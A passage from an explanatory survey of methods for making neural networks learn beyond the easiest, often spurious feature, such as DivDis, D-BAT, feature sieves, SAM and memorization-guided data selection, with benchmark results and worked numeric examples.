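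DivDis reaches the same result if the unlabeled set contains all four combinations of bird and background equally often. Two heads that follow the background always agree, and their mutual information is one bit. If one head follows the bird instead, all four pairs of answers are equally common and the mutual information is zero.

### Results with a perfect shortcut

Lee and colleagues removed the minority groups from the Waterbirds training set, so that the background predicted every label. They used the original validation images, without their labels, as the unlabeled set. All the methods in this comparison had two heads or models:

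| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, better member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| Gradient-alignment penalty | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The second row shows that a good selection method is useless if every candidate model relies on the background. The third row is a harsh test of the gradient penalty, which had needed dozens of models on the collages.

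On the original Waterbirds, where the shortcut has exceptions, DivDis did about as well as Just Train Twice when both used group labels for tuning (85.6% against 86.7%). Without group labels, DivDis did much better (81.0% against 62.5%). On CelebA, DivDis reached 55.0%, while Just Train Twice reached 81.1% with group labels and 40.6% without them.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on stacked images with a perfect shortcut. They also used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the test hospital does not appear in the training set. In one version, the unlabeled examples came from the test distribution. In the other, they came from different categories of objects or a different hospital:

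| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabeled test data | D-BAT, other unlabeled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit above clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit above car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The drop from 73.3% to 58.0% may reflect a weakness the researchers acknowledge. If the unlabeled images look different enough from the training images, the second model can tell the two sets apart. It can then use the easy feature on the training images and reverse its answers on the unlabeled ones, without learning anything new about vehicles. The unlabeled images in the 58.0% experiment showed frogs, cats and other objects, but no cars or trucks.

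D-BAT also made little difference where no single shortcut dominated. On Office-Home, which contains images of 65 kinds of household object in several visual styles, it raised accuracy from 50.4% to 51.1%.

### Choosing a model

Neither penalty favors the bird over the background, so if the first model had learned the bird, D-BAT would have pushed the second toward the background. As in the example of the chess book and its arrows, we can't tell from the training data which model is right. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* makes the same point about its photographs of activities, where the labels could equally be names for the places.

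DivDis chooses between its heads using a small number of new labels. It asks a person to label the unlabeled examples on which the heads differ most, 16 by default. When two heads disagree about a two-class example, exactly one is right, so every label is informative. If the better head is right on 80% of such examples, one label identifies it 80% of the time, five labels 94%, and fifteen 99.6%. Labeling examples at random takes more labels, because a label doesn't help identify the better head when both give the same answer. If the heads disagree on a tenth of the data, random labeling takes about ten times as many labels.

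DivDis still needs fewer of these labels than retraining would. With the minority groups removed from Waterbirds and CelebA, it outperformed two methods that had 128 labels while using only four. One method added the labeled examples to ordinary training, and the other retrained the last layer on a group-balanced set of them.

A person can also choose a head by looking at which feature each one uses. On the stacked images, heat maps of the regions that influenced each head showed that one used the digit and the other used the vehicle. This method requires no new labels, but the person must know which feature is supposed to matter. It works best when the features occupy different parts of the image, so it would help less in separating a digit's color from its shape.

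*Evading the Simplicity Bias* does not settle how to choose among the models. It reports the score of whichever model did best on the test data, which is the upper limit for any selection method. To check that this score was not just luck, the researchers took the best model from one test of recognizing objects in paintings and used it to detect horses and people in a different collection of photographs. It scored an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the model chosen the same way from an ordinary set of models.

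Pagliardini and colleagues select the model with the higher validation accuracy. With a perfect shortcut, this can work only if the validation set has labeled examples on which the features conflict. They also consider averaging the two models' predictions instead of choosing one model. The average is uncertain wherever the models disagree. In one test on images from unfamiliar classes, ordinary ensembles often gave probabilities above 0.9, while most probabilities from D-BAT ensembles were below 0.7. Low probabilities can warn a user that an input is ambiguous without resolving the ambiguity.

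### The right unlabeled data and the right network

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined DivDis and D-BAT on the assumption that someone always picks the best model afterward. Both methods still often failed, partly because of how often the features conflict in the unlabeled data.

The bird example shows why this matters. Suppose again that the first model follows the background, and that both kinds of bird and both backgrounds are equally common. A second model that copies the first has a penalty of 3.92 under D-BAT and one bit under DivDis, whatever the mix. For a second model that follows the bird, the penalties are:

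| Unlabeled images on which bird and background conflict | D-BAT penalty | DivDis penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 1.97 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 2.95 | 0.19 |
| 0% | 3.92 | 1.00 |

D-BAT works best when the features always conflict, because where they agree, the second model can disagree with the first only by giving a wrong answer. DivDis works best when the features are unrelated. If they always conflict, each head's answer can be predicted from the other's, so the mutual information between the heads, which DivDis tries to minimize, is as high as if the heads were identical.

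Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern on the stacked digits and vehicles. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the unlabeled data moved away from each method's best mix, and changing the penalty strength or adding more models did not make up for the loss. They also proved a version of this result for linear classifiers in two dimensions. In its balanced case, the second D-BAT classifier is the reverse of the first and gets every training example wrong, so that part of the result applies to a penalty strong enough to override the training labels.

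The Waterbirds test favored DivDis because the validation images show each kind of bird against land and water backgrounds equally often. Someone with unlabeled photographs from a new setting would not usually know how often each class appears with the shortcut feature, and estimating this requires knowing what the shortcut is.

Requiring diversity alone also leaves far too many possibilities. Suppose the true labels of four unlabeled images are 1111. Seven models could label them 1100, 1010, 1001, 0011, 0101, 0110 and 0000. These labelings are diverse, since no two agree on more than two images, but none gets more than two right. Benoit and colleagues proved that such sets exist for larger collections, with almost twice as many models as images. Two models are enough in practice only because the network and its pretraining already favor a few sensible rules.

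The choice of network made a large difference. On Waterbirds without minority groups and on Office-Home, the best combination of architecture and pretraining beat the second best by 10 to 20 percentage points, and a different combination was best on each dataset. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a network, since the highest-scoring one did badly with both methods. Training more models did not close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two or five models.

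Which network worked best also depended on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task from CIFAR-10 in which two false rules matched all the training labels. A fully connected network tended to learn one of these rules, and a ResNet-18 the other. When the unlabeled images always contradicted the fully connected network's rule, D-BAT reached 89.2% with that network and 56.7% with the ResNet. When they contradicted the ResNet's rule instead, it reached 55.4% with the fully connected network and 77.0% with the ResNet. D-BAT can only steer the second model away from what the first one learned, so the unlabeled data must contradict the false rule the first model learned.

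### Larger models and newer methods

Later work tries to require less of the unlabeled data. Rubinstein and Scimeca (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, use no separate unlabeled set. They encourage models to disagree on hard training examples, identified during training, and report large benefits on ImageNet. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address perfect shortcuts by requiring models to disagree on only some of the unlabeled inputs. This should help when the features usually agree on those inputs, because D-BAT would then push its second model toward wrong answers.

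Adding heads to a large pretrained model takes much less compute than training new models. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) adds 100 heads to a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. The heads add only 0.03% to the model's two billion parameters. The method adds the output of a fixed random network to each head instead of using a diversity penalty. It weights each head by e^(−errors), where errors is the number of mistakes the head makes on a few labeled comparisons. A head with no errors on five comparisons gets about 20 times the weight of a head with three.

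Across 32 sets of personal preferences, this improved accuracy by 20%. But the heads covered only part of the range of possible preferences. Reweighting them toward harmless answers raised accuracy on harmlessness to 57.7%, from 52.2% for the original reward model, while fine-tuning reached 73.3%. But fine-tuning cut accuracy on helpfulness to 32.1%, compared with 64.2% after reweighting. The method worked poorly when the inputs themselves changed greatly, and reweighting cannot recover a feature that no head uses.

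Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, apply gradient penalties to pretrained image models that keep adapting to unlabeled test images. The usual method adjusts a model to make its predictions more confident, but confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Five runs on blurred images ended with almost the same confidence, while their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Shamsi and colleagues instead adapt several copies of the model's normalization layers, penalize similarity between the copies' input gradients and average their predictions. (The minus sign in the printed formula is probably an error, since it would reward aligned gradients, contrary to the text.) The full method improved accuracy by 1% to 4%. Part of that gain comes from averaging alone, since keeping several copies without the gradient penalty improved one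 model by 2.23 points when it adapted to one image at a time.

Averaging models' predictions can help even when every model relies on spurious features. Suppose a picture shows a cow. One model gives 50% to dog, 40% to cow and 10% to cat, while another gives 50% to cat, 40% to cow and 10% to dog. Both are wrong, but their average gives 40% to cow and 30% to each of the others. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) found many such corrections when combining a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version, and argues that using many different spurious features weakens the influence of each. Averaging probabilities cannot make these corrections with only two classes, because if both models favor the wrong class, their average does too. It also fails when all the models share one shortcut, as in the slab experiment.

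Ordinary ensembles are therefore harder to beat on natural images than on the slab data. Yunis overcame the preference for digits on the stacked images by restricting the singular vectors of the networks' weights, but the method did not work on harder tasks or larger architectures. For larger image classifiers, ensembles trained with a direct penalty on similarity between models did beat ensembles of independently trained models. Yunis suggests that finding more varied solutions will require a way to isolate structured subsets of the training data.

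## Making a single network learn more than the easiest feature

When researchers train several models, someone has to choose among them. Researchers have also tried to make a single network use more features by changing its internal representations, loss, weight updates, data or architecture. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* argues that generalizing to shifted data always requires information beyond ordinary training examples. With a single network, researchers often supply this information when they choose the training settings, so the data they use for tuning can matter as much as the method.

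### Erasing easy features from the early layers

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, assume that easy features appear in a network's early layers and prevent later layers from learning harder ones. They attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternate between two steps:

- **Identify.** The main network trains as usual, while the auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the intermediate layer. The auxiliary network's gradient does not reach the main network, so it can use only features that are already there.
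- **Erase.** Every 10 to 90 batches, the researchers freeze the auxiliary network and update only the main layers below it. They train these layers to make the auxiliary network give every class the same probability, which removes the features it was using.

The position of the auxiliary network determines which features the sieve removes. A shallow network attached to an early layer can detect only easy features, while a deeper one attached to a later layer may also detect complex features worth keeping. Tiwari and Shenoy tried three positions in a ResNet-18, and each was best on at least one dataset.

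On MNIST-CIFAR, the sieve was tuned on images with randomized digits, so that only the photographs were informative. The resulting network ignored the digits: its accuracy was about chance (48.9%) when the photographs were random. But its accuracy with random digits was only 62.4%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. The sieve removed the easy feature, but the network learned little of the hard one. The sieve worked far better on colored digits, where accuracy with random colors rose from 57.0% to 99.5%.

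The gains on photographs were large, but only some of these experiments avoided using shifted examples or group labels for tuning:

| Test | Ordinary training | Feature sieve | Extra information used for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities in unusual places | 35.3% | 65.8% | None |
| Activities in unusual places | 51.9% | 72.1% | Images from the test set |
| CelebA, average over groups | 70.3% | 89.0% | Group labels |
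| Animals, some in new settings | 75.9% | 86.2% | Images with new settings |
| ImageNet-A (images that ImageNet models misclassify) | 24.9% | 40.0% | None |

The first row is the most impressive because the background matched the activity in every training and validation image. However, the sieve started from ImageNet weights, so part of the gain may come from pretraining. In the same comparison, ordinary training starting from self-supervised features (learned without labels) reached 60.9%.

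Erasing the easy feature is a mistake if it is the core one. Tiwari and Shenoy therefore search over settings that include no erasing and choose those with the lowest validation error. When they randomized the digits' shapes, rather than the colors, in the validation images, the tuned network kept using color. But if color and shape both predict every validation label, validation error does not favor a network that uses the core feature.

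### Reconstructing features from the output

In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) try to make better use of features the network has already learned. They suggest that networks store many copies of easy features and few of hard ones. In a small network trained on colored digits, 26 of the 32 units in the last hidden layer closely tracked color and only four tracked shape.

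A feature with more copies in the hidden layer has more influence because the max-margin solution spreads its weight over the copies. Suppose two features are equally informative, but the hidden layer contains five copies of the first and one of the second. The smallest-norm classifier gives all six units the same weight, so the first feature counts five times as much as the second.

The remedy penalizes the error that a second, usually linear, model makes when reconstructing the hidden features from the network's outputs. Shape is hard to reconstruct from an output that reflects only color. Addepalli and colleagues proved that, in the example with copies, minimizing the largest reconstruction error gives the two features equal total weight, because five copies have the same largest error as one. They also used a version that adds up the errors. The argument does not apply to that version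 because each copy counts separately.

Training has three stages: training the network normally, retraining the last layer with the penalty, and fine-tuning the other layers with the penalty while the last layer stays frozen. Without the freeze, the network could keep the penalty low by dropping its hard features, because copies of a single easy feature are simple to reconstruct.

They tested this on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, replacing the digit's features with their average to measure what the network could do with the photograph alone:

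| Training | Accuracy from the photograph |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.9% |
| Last layer retrained with the penalty | 59.1% |
| Other layers then fine-tuned, last layer frozen | 68.1% |
| All layers fine-tuned instead | 62.1% |
| Trained with random digits | 88.5% |

The digit and the photograph had separate feature extractors, so this was an easier test than the original MNIST-CIFAR. Yunis considers that design too task-specific to scale. But the penalty also raised the average accuracy of ordinary image classifiers from 63.3% to 66.8% on DomainBed, a group of benchmarks whose test images come from domains not seen in training. The researchers tuned the settings using only images from the training domains.

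The method does not require knowing what the shortcut is, but it has no way to favor the core feature. In the example with copies, a classifier that weights the two features equally is right half the time when they conflict. This is an improvement if the copied feature is spurious, because the original classifier was always wrong on those examples. If the copied feature is the core one, the original classifier was always right on them, and the penalty lowers that accuracy to 50%.

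### Penalizing information shared with a simple model

Spectral decoupling and the margin-control losses change the objective to limit a network's outputs. In *Mitigating simplicity bias in deep learning for improved OOD generalization and robustness*, Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2023) instead penalize the information that a network's predictions share with a simple model's.

A penalty of this kind needs to compare predictions among examples with the same label, because any two accurate models share information about the label. Suppose a simple model follows a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, and the two labels are equally common. A network that always uses a perfect core feature shares 0.71 bits with the simple model, although it doesn't use the shortcut. Once the label is known, this network shares no information with the simple model, while a network that copies the simple model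 still shares 0.29 bits. Comparing examples with the same label therefore penalizes only the network that uses the shortcut.

If the shortcut is always right, the penalty on shared information is zero for both networks, because the label determines every prediction. Comparing the networks' confidence as well as their chosen classes could still show a difference.

The method requires someone to decide how simple the first model should be, assuming it will learn the shortcut and not the core feature. If the easy feature is actually a core feature that predicts imperfectly, the penalty still pushes the network away from it. Ordinary validation data can help set the penalty's strength if the harder feature predicts better, as in Shah and colleagues' noisy-slab experiment, but not if both features predict perfectly.

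### Retraining without the strongest directions

Yunis's method, mentioned earlier for its results on stacked images, changes the updates. It assumes that a trained network's most important features lie along the top singular directions of its weight matrices. After each round of training, Yunis takes the top three input directions from every matrix, resets the weights and trains again without those directions. If the columns of V are the blocked directions, each gradient G becomes

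G(I − VVᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. He projects the weights in the same way, and each round adds three directions to V.

Suppose a layer has one input for the digit and another for the photograph, and the first round used only the digit. A gradient of (5, 1) then becomes (0, 1), so the next network can learn only from the photograph.

On MNIST-CIFAR, the first layer's top two directions were digit detectors after the first round. Networks in the next rounds picked up finer details of the digits, and only later networks relied heavily on the photographs. By then, swapping the photographs between classes caused errors on more than 60% of images, while swapping the digits caused errors on less than 50%, down from nearly 100%. Training with Muon did not work, and neither did treating each matrix as one long vector, which only required the new gradient to be perpendicular to the old directions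 overall.

The method helped little on larger image classifiers. Yunis trained networks on ImageNet, then fitted linear classifiers on their features to recognize another dataset's categories. Ensembles trained with the projections reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for ordinary ensembles.

One likely reason is that perpendicular directions can carry nearly the same information. Suppose a blocked direction has one entry of 1 and 100 entries of 0.1. Changing the small entries to −0.1 gives a perpendicular direction with the same large entry. If the small entries respond mainly to noise, the network can relearn the same feature through the large entry. It might also store the feature in a different arrangement of units and compensate in the next layer.

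The projections require no information about the shortcut, but someone must decide which round to keep. Validation error rose over the rounds as networks came to depend on the harder photographs. (One figure caption says it fell, probably by mistake.) Choosing the round with the lowest ordinary validation error would therefore select an early network that uses the digits. If the digits were the core feature, this would be the right choice, and later rounds would only make the network worse.

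### Balancing features with sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also changes the updates, but doesn't forbid any feature. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue that SAM slows the learning of features a network has already learned well and makes training examples count more equally.

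Both effects come from computing the gradient after a small step that raises the loss. A simplified version of SAM takes this step only in the last layer. Suppose an easy feature has a value of 4 and a hard one a value of 1, each multiplied by the label, and both have a weight of 1, so the margin is 5. A step of length 0.5 in the direction that raises the loss most reduces the weights to about 0.51 and 0.88. The gradient that reaches each feature is proportional to its weight, so the easy feature now gets a smaller share. The margin also falls to 2.9, which makes the example's gradient factor about 7.5 times as large. Examples with large margins tend to lose the most margin, so they regain some influence.

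Springer and colleagues measured how well the networks encoded each feature by training a linear classifier on data in which the two features were unrelated:

| Dataset | Feature | Error after SGD | Error after SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair color | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| CelebA | Gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Bird | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Digit | 0.1% | 0.1% |
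| MNIST-CIFAR | Photograph | 12.7% | 10.2% |

SAM improved the encoding of both features on CelebA and Waterbirds, although the difference for backgrounds was within the variation between runs. Even with SGD, the networks encoded hair color and birds better than gender and backgrounds, so the core feature was the easier one by this measure. ImageNet pretraining may explain this. The result also fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that networks on these datasets mostly learn the core feature but give it too little weight.

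The MNIST-CIFAR result is harder to reconcile with other work. An error of 12.7% after SGD means the network encoded the vehicles well, whereas a classifier trained on the middle layers of five networks from Yunis's early rounds had an error of about 35%. The experiments must have differed in some important way.

These measurements show what the network encodes, not what it relies on. Making its predictions depend on the bird still requires retraining the last layer on balanced examples. The researchers chose the learning rate and the size of SAM's step using a validation set, without needing to know which feature was spurious. SAM is relatively safe when the easy feature is the core one, because it doesn't erase that feature. But it may improve the encoding of a harder spurious feature, which the original last layer could then use. SAM's effect may also be small, as it was in Gangavarapu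 and colleagues' simplified transformer.

### Finding and rebalancing examples

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, change the data instead. They start from a condition for the shortcut to dominate early training. Let β_s be the strength of the shortcut, β_c the strength of the core feature, and α the share of training examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. The shortcut dominates if

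β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

At the start of training, every example pushes the network to use the core feature correctly, while the average push toward the shortcut is proportional to 2α − 1, as with statistical skew. In the NTK approximation, the average margins therefore begin to change at the rates

majority: ½[β_c + β_s(2α − 1)],

minority: ½[β_c − β_s(2α − 1)].

If the shortcut is twice as strong as the core feature, with β_s = 2 and β_c = 1, this gives:

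| Shortcut agrees with the label | Majority rate | Minority rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 0.3 |

When the shortcut matches the label in 95% of training examples, as in Waterbirds, learning initially makes the network worse on minority examples if the shortcut is more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. This condition covers only the beginning of training and assumes that separate parts of the network process the two features. It does not determine which feature the network ends up relying on, because misclassified minority examples soon gain influence.

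The rise in minority examples' loss can, however, help identify them without group labels. Fazla and Hashemi first train a deliberately biased model for a tenth of the usual time. After each pass through the data, they give each example a weight of e^(−loss/median loss). An example with a tenth of the median loss gets a weight of 0.90, while one with five times the median loss gets 0.007, so training concentrates on examples the model already has low loss on.

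They then train a second model, adding the logarithms of the first model's probabilities to its outputs. If the first model is 99% confident in the correct answer, the second initially gets almost no gradient from that example, so it learns mainly from examples the first model fails on. Each example gets two scores, its average loss during training under each model. They use average loss as an easily computed substitute for a measure of memorization, which is how much less likely a model is to classify an example correctly if that example is left out of training.

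Finally, they build a smaller training set. They cluster the examples by their losses under the biased model and take examples from the high-loss cluster first. They fill any remaining places from the other cluster, usually choosing examples with a range of scores under the second model. They then train an ordinary network on this smaller set. The proxy-model upsampling of math questions instead used a single loss curve for each example.

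The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last column is for a selection method that uses group labels to take minority examples first and then fills any remaining places with random majority examples:

| Dataset | Ordinary training, all data | Selected tenth | Tenth chosen with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Colored MNIST, ten digits | 56.6% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
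| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 73.2% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| City and country cars | 66.0% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the benefit seems to come from finding the minority examples, since choosing majority examples at random worked just as well. The subset size also suits this dataset, because a tenth of its images is about 480, enough for all 240 minority images and an equal number from the majority. When 40% of the data was kept, worst-group accuracy fell to 88.6%. Choosing the best size in advance would require estimating the number of minority examples. Average accuracy on Waterbirds also fell, from 98.0% to 92.8%.

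The comparison with group labels is less fair on the cats and dogs dataset. A tenth of the dataset is 180 images, fewer than its 300 minority examples, so the label-based selection contained no majority examples. With a fifth of the data, label-based selection did better than Fazla and Hashemi's method, 80.8% against 76.9%.

Fazla and Hashemi did not tune the training settings or use early stopping. They took common settings from earlier studies, which may themselves have used group labels. For Colored MNIST, they also turned off the selection across a range of scores. The method cannot find minority examples if the shortcut has no exceptions. If the easy feature is the core one, the biased model will learn it, and the high-loss examples are likely to be mislabeled or unusual, so prioritizing them could make the network worse.

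### Learning the activation function

Teney and colleagues' 2025 search for better activation functions suggested that the simplicity bias helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In their 2026 work on transformers, they use data to choose the bias, replacing the network's fixed nonlinear functions with adjustable curves made of straight segments. They fit the network's weights on most of the training data and the curves on the rest, typically about 20%. Several networks with different starting weights share the same curves, which keeps the curves from fitting the peculiarities of one network. They then freeze the curves and train a new network from scratch.

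On algorithmic problems, the benefits of the new architectures mostly transferred only between closely related tasks, such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. Many of these architectures did worse than a standard transformer on other problems. Changes that helped with natural language transferred better.

The held-out data determine which bias the method finds. To help transformers copy sequences longer than those in training, the researchers fitted the weights on lengths of 2 to 10 and the curves on lengths of 2 to 15. The models then did better on lengths of 16 to 20, though still not perfectly. This required examples of the kind of shift the models were meant to handle. If the held-out data contain the same shortcut as the training data, nothing in the search favors an architecture that avoids it. If the easy feature is the core one, the search can keep a strong simplicity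 bias, so it is less likely to do harm than a method that always suppresses easy features.
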